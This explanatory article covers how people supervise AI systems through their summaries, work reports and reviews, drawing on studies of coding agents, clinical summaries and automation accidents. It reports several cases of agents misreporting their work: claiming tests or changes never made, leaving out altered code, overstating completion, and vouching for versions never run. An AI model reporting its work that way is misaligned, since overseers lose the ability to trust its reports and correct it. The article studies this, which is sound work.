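# How people check AI-written summaries and reviews when they supervise automated systems

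## What does it mean to check a summary or review instead of the work itself?

People who supervise automated systems often judge the work from a shorter text about it. A doctor reads a machine-written summary of a patient's record before a visit. A programmer reads the message a coding tool leaves when it finishes, or an AI model's comments on a colleague's proposed change. The process starts with the primary work, which may be code a system wrote, purchases it made on a website, a patient's record or an answer to a question. An AI system then writes an account of that work, from a few sentences to a few pages long. A person reads the account and reaches a verdict, which may be to accept the work, reject it, send it back or look closer.

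Much recent research on this chain concerns agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe how the user states a goal, a language model turns it into a plan, and software carries out the plan. The user therefore delegates decisions about how to do the task as well as the work itself. Most agents show the user a trace, a record of their steps. According to Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a trace may include the planned steps, descriptions of individual actions, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Parts of a trace are therefore themselves accounts of the work.

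The agent that did a task often writes the closing report on it too. In other cases, a separate system writes the summary, as when a language model condenses a patient's record or describes a change that another agent made. A review assesses the work by listing faults, giving a verdict ("ready to merge", "two serious problems"), or both. The person reading it can adopt its judgment without forming their own.

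### Why people read accounts at all

The most obvious reason to check a summary instead of the work itself is the length of the work. Passi and Singh describe a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering and produced a raw log of 7,230 words. Most of a log like this is useless to a checker. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 runs of web agents by hand and counted about 12 steps per run, of which about three mattered for verifying the answer. The rest were things like page loads, scrolling and abandoned searches.

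Agents also work while their users do something else. Zhang and colleagues point out that people delegate tasks they could do themselves because the tasks are tedious, and that a user who watches every step saves very little effort.

Some users lack the expertise to read the primary work, or to read it well. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and barely look at the code. For them, the agent's report may be the main basis for accepting the work. A later agent may also read the report when it picks up the task, so an error in it can affect work done after that decision.

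### An invoicing bug

Suppose a small firm's billing program charges sales tax on the full price even when the customer has a discount. Someone asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent edits the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone must accept before it is merged into the program. The pull request includes a diff, which shows line by line what changed, and a description, which is the agent's own report: "Fixed the tax calculation on discounted invoices and added tests for it. All tests pass."

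The diff contains two edits. One, in the tax function, does correct the bug. The other, in a different file, changes a rounding rule that the whole program shares. The program used to add up the tax on an invoice and round once at the end, but now it rounds the tax on every line. For three items at $1.30 each and a tax rate of 8%, the old rule gives 31 cents of tax and the new one gives 30. The diff contains no test files. The command log shows that the agent ran the existing tests and that they passed, but none of those tests involves a discount or a fraction of a cent.

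"Added tests" is a false claim, a statement in the account that is not true of the primary work. The rounding rule is a missing fact, something important that the account leaves out. "All tests pass" is misleading emphasis, a literally true statement placed where it seems to support something it does not. Because it comes right after a mention of new tests, it looks like evidence for the fix, but no test exercised the fix.

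*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the recorded steps and the delivered files. A report by GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a program on two development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. A report by DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four regressions (tasks on which the delivered version did worse) that the model had recorded.

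Misleading emphasis is common in the cases that Yang and colleagues collected. They analysed 339 claims from agents' reports that users had challenged and the agents had then corrected or withdrawn. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing checks. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and ended its report with "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, and the pull request that the user cared about had not changed.

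An account can also mention a fact with too little detail to be useful. If the invoicing report had added "minor cleanup in money helpers", it would have mentioned the rounding edit, but readers would not have learned that totals would change. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two people to sort a sample of the facts that a reader could not recover from agents' reports. Both put more than half of the missing information, by weight, under "mentioned but insufficient".

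Yang and colleagues separate claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond what the records show, which may still turn out to be true. "Fixed the tax calculation" was the second kind. No one had run a discounted invoice through the program when the agent wrote it, but the claim was correct.

Other accounts of the same change would have different faults. A language model that summarised only the diff would probably mention the rounding edit, which makes up half the diff, but could easily miss the lack of tests, because a diff doesn't record work that wasn't done. A model reviewing the change might report "no problems found" if it mistook the rounding edit for part of the task. It might also report a nonexistent fault in the tax function, which someone could spend an afternoon investigating.

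### What each way of checking can find

A programmer on the billing team who reads only the agent's report can check it against what she knows about the program, against common sense, and for internal consistency. That would catch a claim of 400 new tests for a two-line fix. It would not help with the invoicing report, in which every sentence is ordinary. Guessing from what agents usually do would not help her much either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 fixes in which agents had tried to make programs faster and found a changed test file in 37% of them, so fixes with and without tests are both common. Reading alone finds what is implausible. Even so, some participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked further only when something in the output seemed unlikely or wrong.

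Tracing claims back takes more work and finds more. For each sentence, the programmer opens the record that would settle it. She checks "Added tests" against the list of changed files, finds no test file there, and rejects the claim in under a minute. For "All tests pass", she opens the command log and sees that the tests are old ones. To settle "fixed", she has to run a discounted invoice herself. Yang and colleagues suggest similar questions for anyone about to accept an agent's work. When an agent claims the job is complete, they would have the reader ask which required outcome the record establishes, and under which conditions. For a test result or a status, they would have the reader ask whether the evidence belongs to the version in question. In one of their cases, an agent reported a live service as "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but the health check, though real, was of the previous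 version.

Tracing a claim back to a record helps only if the record is accurate. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had an agent order food from a restaurant's website. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Checking a closing report against the agent's own description of its steps only compares two accounts, which can contain the same mistake.

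The larger limit is that tracing starts from sentences, and no sentence in the invoicing report leads to the rounding rule. As Xu and colleagues write, "A supervisor cannot investigate a failure they were never told occurred." The programmer may come across the rounding edit by luck while she looks for the tests, which is likely if the diff has two edits but unlikely if it has forty changed files.

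To find missing facts on purpose, she has to read from the work to the report. She takes each change in the diff, asks whether the task called for it, and looks for it in the report. She can also start from a record the agent did not write, such as the files on disk, an automatic log of commands, or the restaurant's own cart page. A script can do a crude version of this comparison without a person. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test that gives an agent a small set of program files and a one-line instruction, then compares what the agent changed with what it wrote afterwards. Among other things, the script counts runs with a false claim, where the agent's final message claims passing tests when it ran none, and runs with a missing fact, where the agent ran a destructive command and never mentioned it.

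Even the diff leaves out part of the agent's work. Xu and colleagues examined one run in which an agent was working on Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent noticed that, with certain custom set-ups, a user who changed a password and then returned on another device could get a server error instead of being logged out normally. The reports did not convey this risk. A diff shows only the changes an agent made, so a reviewer would have needed the full record of the run to learn that the agent had noticed the risk and left it alone.

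Reading code is also a weaker check than running it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added calls to create some missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. Anyone reading the code would have seen the calls, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The agent looked at its routine again only after the user challenged the claim. It then found that the routine threw away every instruction it received, because each one began with a comment.

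The checker also has to know enough to recognise a problem. If she doesn't know that the firm's accountant reconciles totals to the cent, she will think the rounding edit is just tidying.

The supervisor can also ask the agent about its work, which can work well when her questions are specific. When Xu and colleagues put specific questions about a run to the agent that had done it, about 94% of the answers were right, far more than another model could get from the reports alone. But those questions came from the full record of the run, and a supervisor without that record has to suspect a problem, such as the rounding rule, before she can ask about it. The agent's answer to an open request to explain what happened is weaker evidence because, as Passi and Singh warn, a model's explanations after the fact can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

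### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The person ultimately accepts or rejects the machine's output, and either choice can be a mistake. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. A common definition of appropriate reliance is agreeing with the system when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this definition but notes that the literature does not define the term well.

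| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **System wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The distinction between over-reliance and under-reliance is older than AI agents. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, called over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe disuse in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The causes of over-reliance are better known and include automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for other information, and complacency, which means checking a machine less often than its reliability and the stakes call for.

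The two errors are seldom equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues this about community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. The stakes are lower in invoicing, but the errors are still unequal. Rejecting a good fix wastes an hour or so, while merging the rounding change sends wrong bills to every customer until someone complains.

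Merging the agent's pull request as it stands is therefore over-reliance, and rejecting it counts as appropriate. The best response would be to keep the tax edit, drop the rounding edit and ask for the tests, but the table has no cell for that. Using the table also requires deciding whether "right" refers to the code or the report. Without the rounding edit, the code would be correct but the report would still contain a false claim. If "right" refers to the code, a programmer who merged that version because she believed the report's claim about the tests would be counted as relying on it appropriately, but only by luck.

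Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that tested agents on data about the movement of fruit flies. One agent's averages fell within the accepted range, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. But the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to be typical. Whether the scientists should have accepted the result depends on whether they had asked for a number or an analysis.

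Someone can also score well on the table without checking anything. If an agent's changes are right 95 times in 100, a person who merges everything unread shows appropriate reliance in 95 cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, raises this as a weakness of the simple measure, which does not distinguish people who discerned that the advice was right from people who merely agreed with it. Most of the experiments avoid this problem by having people answer first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. Researchers can then count, in cases where the first answer and the advice differed, how often people gave up a wrong answer for right advice and how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice. The programmer on the billing team has no first answer, because she gave the bug to the agent so that she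 wouldn't have to try fixing it herself.

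## How often are AI-written summaries and reviews wrong?

The agent's report on the invoicing bug makes three claims, one of them false, and leaves out a change that would alter customers' bills. That is one bad report out of one if you count reports, or one false claim in three if you count claims. The omission is harder to express as a rate, because you would first have to decide how many facts a good report should contain. Researchers have counted in each of these ways, with different models and different judges, and their error rates for summaries range from under 2% to nearly half.

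### Descriptions of code changes

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often coding agents' descriptions of their pull requests fail to match the diff. They used a formula to give a score between 0 and 1 to each of 23,247 closed pull requests that five agents had opened in public projects.

The formula adds three scores. The first, worth 0.3 of the total, compares the description's length with the amount of code changed. The second, worth 0.4, checks file types, so if the description mentions tests, the diff should include a test file. The third, worth 0.3, checks whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Two of the researchers sorted 600 of the pull requests by hand into aligned, partly aligned and misaligned. The team set the cut-off at 0.61 because that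 value best reproduced the hand labels. Anything below it counts as a strong mismatch.

By that rule, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were strong mismatches. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, 0.9% for Claude Code, 0.8% for OpenAI Codex and 0.4% for Devin. The Claude Code figure is based on only two mismatches in 220 pull requests, so it could easily have been several times higher. Routine maintenance had the highest rate of any task type (4.0%), and documentation and test changes had the lowest (1.0% each). The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents that wrote them are more than a year old.

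The researchers classified by hand the mismatches in 432 pull requests, a looser group than the 406 because it includes partial mismatches. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it never made. In 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was boilerplate or a placeholder. The mix differed a lot by agent. Claims of changes never made accounted for 74% of Copilot's cases, while Cursor's most common fault was leaving out significant changes.

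The 1.7% is almost certainly too low. Against the hand labels, the formula caught 55% of the clearly misaligned pull requests (a recall of 0.548), and about a quarter of the ones it flagged were not clearly misaligned (a precision of 0.742). That works out to 42 misaligned pull requests among the 600, of which the formula caught 23 and missed 19, or about 3% of those it passed. If that share held for everything it passed in the full set, the true rate would be about 4.6%. That is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores and so probably included more borderline cases than a random sample would. Correcting the 1.7% by precision and recall alone gives 2.4%, which is probably too low because the formula flagged a larger share of the 600 (5%) than of the full set (under 2%). A true rate of 3% or 4% would fit the data.

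The formula also can't detect false claims about what the code does, because no part of it compares the description with the code's behaviour. An agent could write "now handles empty invoices" above code that crashes on them and lose no marks, provided the length, file types and vocabulary looked right. The invoicing report might fall just below the cut-off because it mentions tests without a test file. With full marks elsewhere, it would score 0.6 even if it got nothing for file types. The unmentioned rounding edit would barely lower its score.

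Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the strongly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Merging took 55.8 hours on average for the mismatched ones and 16.0 for the others. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Some of the gap may well arise because reviewers notice bad descriptions and hold them against the agent. But Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look out for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that many of the mismatches were abandoned drafts that maintainers would have closed whatever the description said. Mismatches were still associated with lower acceptance and slower merging in a regression that controlled for the agent, the task type and the size of the change, but that doesn't establish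 that the descriptions caused either. Experiments in which people read reports with known errors test this more directly.

Other studies of the same collection of pull requests found that the descriptions generally matched the code. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They used language models trained on code to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers, then measured the cosine similarity of the two lists, where 1 is a perfect match. Agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93 with one model, while agents averaged 0.83 and people 0.78 with another. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents scored slightly higher than people on descriptions of single commits (the saved steps that make up a pull request), at 0.72 against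 0.68, and slightly lower on descriptions of whole pull requests, at 0.86 against 0.88.

These scores show little more than that the descriptions are about the right subject. Falsely adding "and added tests" to a true description of a tax fix would hardly change them. Gong and colleagues tried the same technique, with a different model, to detect mismatches. It flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and on the hand-labelled set only 8% of its flags were correct. Ogenrwot and Businge looked only at merged pull requests, which excludes most of the strong mismatches. Pham and Ghaleb's whole-request score compares the description with the commit messages, and the agent wrote both, so an error repeated in both would raise the score.

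Pham and Ghaleb also mention earlier work on machine-written text about code, which found invented content in about 20% of commit messages and 50% of review comments. Both rates are far above 1.7%, probably in part because the earlier work counted any invented detail, while the 1.7% figure covers only descriptions that fit their diffs badly overall.

Closing messages to users are a different kind of report from pull request descriptions, and some of the best evidence on closing messages doesn't show how often they are wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 69% of claims overstated the work, but the sample included only claims that users had already caught, so the figure doesn't show how many reports overstate. The scripted test in *Low-Cost Assays* can measure how often faults occur because it counts every run, whether or not anyone complains, but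 only for the few kinds of fault the script looks for.

### Summaries of patients' records

In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried a tool that summarises a patient's notes inside the hospital's record system. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed their feedback in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. The physicians rated 208 summaries and left written comments on 147. Two reviewers then labelled the comments, and could give a comment more than one label. Missing information came up 46 times, confusing information 20 times, invented or wrong information five times, and positive remarks 71 times.

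One physician pointed out that the summary left out the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. One of the five wrong summaries called the narrowing of a heart valve moderate, when the cardiology note recorded it as severe. A doctor would find this error only by opening the note.

The physicians commented only on what they happened to notice, and nobody compared each summary with its notes line by line, so 46 out of 147 (31%) is not a reliable omission rate. Kahl and colleagues argue that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. If they are right, the true ratio of omissions to inventions is larger than 46 to 5.

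Some of the omissions also happened because the model could not take in all the notes, which may not be a problem for newer tools. The tool used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the notes and the summary together. One physician complained that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. Limits of this kind came up 27 times. Current models accept far more text. In the transplant case, however, the model had the note and still left the fact out.

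Error rates depend heavily on the unit being counted, as two evaluations by other groups, quoted by Kahl and colleagues, show. In one evaluation of 100 AI-written emergency department summaries, 47% left out something clinically relevant. In another, covering 450 clinical notes, the omission rate was 3.45% and the rate of invented content was 1.47%. The rates in the second evaluation cannot be shares of notes, because 1.47% of 450 is 6.6 notes, so the unit must be smaller, most likely a sentence or a single fact. If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention and the errors fall independently, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one.

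Models do better in comparisons with summaries written by doctors. For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues had seven British primary care doctors invent 70 patient records, each with ten consultations. A doctor and GPT-4 each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both versions with the full record available. The raters slightly preferred the doctors' summaries overall (7.39 out of 10 against 7.00). They found GPT-4's summaries less likely to omit something important but much more likely to include unnecessary material. They reported 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. One of GPT-4's inaccuracies was an invented reason for a higher dose of a diabetes drug. The summary attributed the increase to worsening control, but the doctor had raised the dose because the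 patient tolerated the drug well.

The raters weren't told who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have raised or lowered the scores. The summaries also date from the winter of 2023–24.

*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with emergency doctors at writing the single sentence that opens a patient's note. For 99 visits, emergency physicians rated the treating doctor's sentence and GPT-4o's without being told which was which. They rated GPT-4o's higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5) and completeness (3.69 against 3.25), and preferred it in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the doctors, because the raters judged both sentences against notes from the patient's previous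 hospital stay. GPT-4o had worked from those notes, but the treating doctor had also met the patient, so something true that the doctor learned at the bedside could have looked like an error. In early trials, GPT-4o kept attributing events from past visits to the current one, until the researchers put three similar examples into each prompt.

Physicians at one San Diego hospital complained mostly about omissions, while doctors in a study in England found that GPT-4 omitted less than their colleagues did. The two results are compatible. The English doctors compared GPT-4's summary with another 100-word summary, and any summary that short leaves a lot out. The San Diego physicians compared the summary with what they needed for the patient. Their tool also often couldn't process all the notes, and it used the same fixed prompt for emergency and primary care.

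The pull requests show the opposite pattern, with claims of unmade changes about twice as common as omitted changes. Part of this difference is probably real, because an agent reporting on its own unfinished work can make errors that a summariser of old notes can't. The detection methods also differ. A formula that compares a description with a list of changed files is good at finding unsupported claims, but it can detect an omission only when the description is suspiciously short.

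### Bugs that AI reviewers miss

A review can miss a real fault or report one that doesn't exist. Misses are easier to measure because researchers can find a bug in a project's history that people later confirmed, then have an AI reviewer check the change that introduced it.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested an AI reviewer on CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests with known bugs from 98 public projects. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found afterwards. The AI reviewer can explore the whole project, is not told that there is a bug, and ranks its comments by severity. Three other models then vote on whether any of the first five comments identifies the known bug.

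Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, found 71.9% of the bugs, including 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, found 47.7%. On 800 more tasks from two of a large company's private code collections, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the diff (22.8%, against 46.1% in the public projects), but the researchers estimate that this explains only about a fifth of the drop. The public scores may also be too high, because models may have seen the later fixes to public code in training.

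AI code reviewers that miss a bug have usually opened the file that contains it. Across six leading models, the reviewer opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described behaviour that the code failed to implement. A second AI can therefore repeat a false claim from the account it is checking, so it may not be a fully independent check.

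Two other benchmarks give much lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses 174 changes to public Python projects, each of which introduced a bug that someone later reported and fixed. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, which turns each of 234 comments that human reviewers made on 184 pull requests into an automatic test. In c-CRAB, an AI reviewer comments on the original change, a coding agent revises the code based on those comments, and the reviewer scores if the revised code passes the test.

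| Benchmark | What the reviewer had to find | Best system | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench | A confirmed bug, within the first five comments | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% |
| CR-Bench-v2 | A bug reported after merging | GPT-5-mini, asked to look again for missed bugs | 33.7% |
| c-CRAB | An issue a human reviewer had raised, described well enough for an agent to fix it | Claude Code | 32.1% |

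Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from the choice of models. GPT-5-mini was tested on both benchmarks. It scored 33.4% on the half of CRBugBench that resembles CR-Bench-v2, which consists of bugs found after merging, and almost the same on CR-Bench-v2 itself. The match is partly luck, because one benchmark gave the model the whole project and the other only the diff. But it suggests that the two are about equally hard, and that the low figure in CR-Bench-v2 comes mainly from older and smaller models. Gemini Code Assist, the only commercial product that Pereira and colleagues tested, found 8.1% of the bugs.

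The c-CRAB figure is also low because most of its tests check for a particular change in the code and do not run the program. In one case, a human reviewer had asked for a database field with no length limit. Claude Code noticed that the 200-character limit was too short and suggested a longer one, but this was counted as a miss. All four tools together covered 41.5% of the issues. Human reviewers score 100% only because the benchmark consists of issues they raised. Similarly, the human score of 50% on CRBugBench reflects how its builders chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure human skill.

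### False alarms

Researchers need changes known to be free of faults to measure false alarms properly, but these three benchmarks contain only changes with a known problem. When a reviewer comments on something other than that problem, the comment may be wrong, or it may point to a real fault that nobody had recorded.

The nearest substitute for an error rate is the share of comments that someone judged useful. Two of the researchers behind c-CRAB read 92 AI comments on six pull requests, with the full project available, and found 77 of them (84%) useful. Pereira and colleagues used three AI models as judges, which on average rated 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful. That leaves 16% of comments as noise in the first study and 22% in the second. The true share of wrong comments could be higher, because the judging models were instructed to call a comment noise only if it was really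 annoying or unhelpful and to treat the rest as valid. People also disagree about which comments are useful. When three experienced developers labelled 60 comments, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

A review comment can count as useful even if it concerns style or speed rather than bugs. Most of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it missed more than nine in ten of the known bugs. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments sounded would have been badly misled about how many bugs it caught.

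*CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of the benchmark, described a trade-off between finding more bugs and raising more false alarms. In the second version, asking a model to look again for what it had missed raised both the share of bugs found and the share of comments that were useful, for all four models tested. More comprehensive reviews still take longer to read. On CRBugBench, prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to be more comprehensive raised the share of bugs it caught, among those human reviewers had found, from 71.5% to 78.4%, counting the first ten comments. It also raised the average number of comments from 2.7 to 4.4. That is about 25 more comments to read for each additional known bug, and nobody checked how many of the other 24 were right.

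### Which rates can be compared

The 1.7% for pull request descriptions and the 28% of bugs that Claude Opus 5 misses can't be compared directly, so they don't show that descriptions are much safer to trust than reviews. The 1.7% is a share of all pull requests, most of which were fine, while the 28% is a share of changes that the researchers picked because each one contained a bug.

For the same reason, a miss rate of 28% does not mean that 28% of clean reviews are wrong. Suppose that one change in five has a serious bug and that an AI reviewer catches 72% of them without raising any false alarms. Out of 100 changes, 80 are sound and 20 have a bug, and the reviewer misses an average of 5.6 of those bugs. About 86 changes get a clean review, and about 6.5% of those have a bug. If the reviewer also raised a false alarm on half of the sound changes, only about 46 would get a clean review, and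 about 12% of those would have a bug. The benchmarks provide the catch rate, but a team would have to estimate the bug rate and the false alarm rate from its own projects.

Ratings can't be converted into error rates. GPT-4o's accuracy rating of 4.18 out of 5 could reflect many trivial errors or a few serious ones. The medical figures also can't be compared with the newest ones for code review, because the medical summaries came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the best code reviewer was a model from July 2026. The catch rate on CRBugBench rose quickly, so error rates from 2023 and 2024 models are a poor guide to current tools and are more likely to be too high than too low.

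Comparisons within a single study are much safer than comparisons across studies. The same formula scored Copilot and Codex, the same doctors rated GPT-4 and their colleagues, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 were tested on the same bugs. Even within a study, the ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves. The three AI judges in CR-Bench-v2 agreed on which systems were better but gave quite different scores to the same comments.

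## What did research on pilots and plant operators find about supervising machines?

An error in a summary or review does harm mainly when the person relying on it doesn't notice it. Psychologists and accident investigators studied this kind of failure for decades before AI models reported on their own work. Their subjects were pilots, ships' officers and plant operators, who supervised machines through lamps, gauges and screens.

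### A lamp that showed the command

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when several water pumps stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling water, and a relief valve opened, as designed, to release some of it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the total, escaped in the first 100 minutes. Some of it left through the valve and some through a line the operators were using to drain water.

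The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel showed that the power that opened it was off. The light showed only the command to close, not the valve's position. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, to help with this fault.

Other instruments pointed to an open valve. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the valve as a sign that it was open, and that morning the temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because one valve or another leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. He thought the extra heat was left over from when the valve had opened properly. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building, another sign of a leak, but the operators didn't connect the two.

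A second indicator seemed to confirm the first. The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to it, and that level was rising. Fearing that the system would fill completely, they cut the emergency pumps from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water in the reactor soon began turning to steam, which pushed more water into the tank, so the level kept rising while the reactor was losing coolant. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open.

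Three Mile Island is better evidence that an indirect indicator can mislead busy, attentive people than that people stop paying attention. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the control room had no way to separate the important ones from the rest. One operator later told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The operators' training had taught them to avoid overfilling the system but had not prepared them for a slow leak.

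Closing a backup valve finally stopped the leak, but the Commission couldn't establish whose idea it was. An engineer from the reactor's supplier asked about the valve on a conference call. One operator credited a supervisor who was just coming on shift, but also testified that the crew had run out of other ideas. In two of these three accounts, the idea came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours trusting the light.

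### A map without satellites

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Less than an hour later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, so it estimated the ship's position from its speed and compass heading, without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions. Wind and sea pushed the ship off course for more than 33 hours, and at about 10:25 p.m. on 10 June it ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

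The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps that lasted one second. From then on, its small screen showed the letters SOL and DR, which meant that it had no satellite position and was dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant, and once an hour they read the ship's coordinates off that screen and marked them on a paper chart, but they all testified that they had not seen the letters.

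The ship had plenty of other checks:

| Check | Source of its information | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the chart | The GPS receiver | They matched the planned route |
| Map on the radar screen | The GPS receiver | It showed the ship within 200 metres of its route |
| Position alarm | The same speed and compass data as the receiver | It stayed silent |
| Loran-C, an older radio navigation system | Radio stations on land | It had the right position at the grounding, but the officers did not compare it with the GPS in any regular way |
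| Depth alarm | An echo sounder | It stayed silent because the crew had left it on its harbour setting of zero |
| Buoys and lookouts | The sea itself | The officers misidentified one buoy, missed another and did not act on the lookouts' reports |

The first three checks could not have revealed the error. The position alarm, for instance, would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoning estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same data, the two estimates stayed almost identical however far the ship drifted. The crew had good reason to trust this alarm because it had usually sounded when the GPS signal failed on earlier voyages. The NTSB suggested that it had become their main check on the receiver, although it was meant only as a backup to the letters on the screen.

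The NTSB estimated that if the depth alarm had been at its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The master, who commanded the ship, also relied on what his officers told him. He asked the chief officer several times about the first buoy on the route. The chief officer had seen an object on radar about when and where he expected the buoy, but glare from the setting sun stopped him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, miles to the west. He told the master that the ship had passed the buoy and that he had detected it on radar, but did not mention that he had never seen it. The next officer on watch missed the second buoy but told the master he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". In the terms used for AI-written accounts, the chief officer's answer had a missing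 fact and the next officer's was a false claim. Both answers were based on the same faulty display.

The NTSB blamed over-reliance on the automation, poor training, flawed equipment design and the second officer's failure to act. Its investigators thought that three and a half years of reliable service had led the officers to believe they no longer needed a second source for the ship's position. The autopilot's maker had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

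### Long watches

Psychologists had known since the 1940s that watching for rare events is hard. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated a radar operator's watch in the laboratory. Participants watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and responded when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed a larger share of the double jumps after the first half-hour than during it. Researchers now call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

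Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), explained why automation tends to create supervisory jobs. Engineers automate the parts of a task they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including noticing when the automation fails. An operator who no longer controls the process by hand loses the practice needed to take over. The operator must also judge the decisions of a system that engineers installed because they thought it would decide better than a person could.

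Bainbridge doubted the common remedy of having operators keep a log to stay alert, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the Royal Majesty did much the same twelve years later, when they copied coordinates from a screen that also showed the coordinates were unreliable.

### Automation that never seems to change

Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer directly, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people supervise a machine that checks for faults. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation kept an aircraft on course, managed its fuel and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges. They had to catch the gauge faults that the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some volunteers, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

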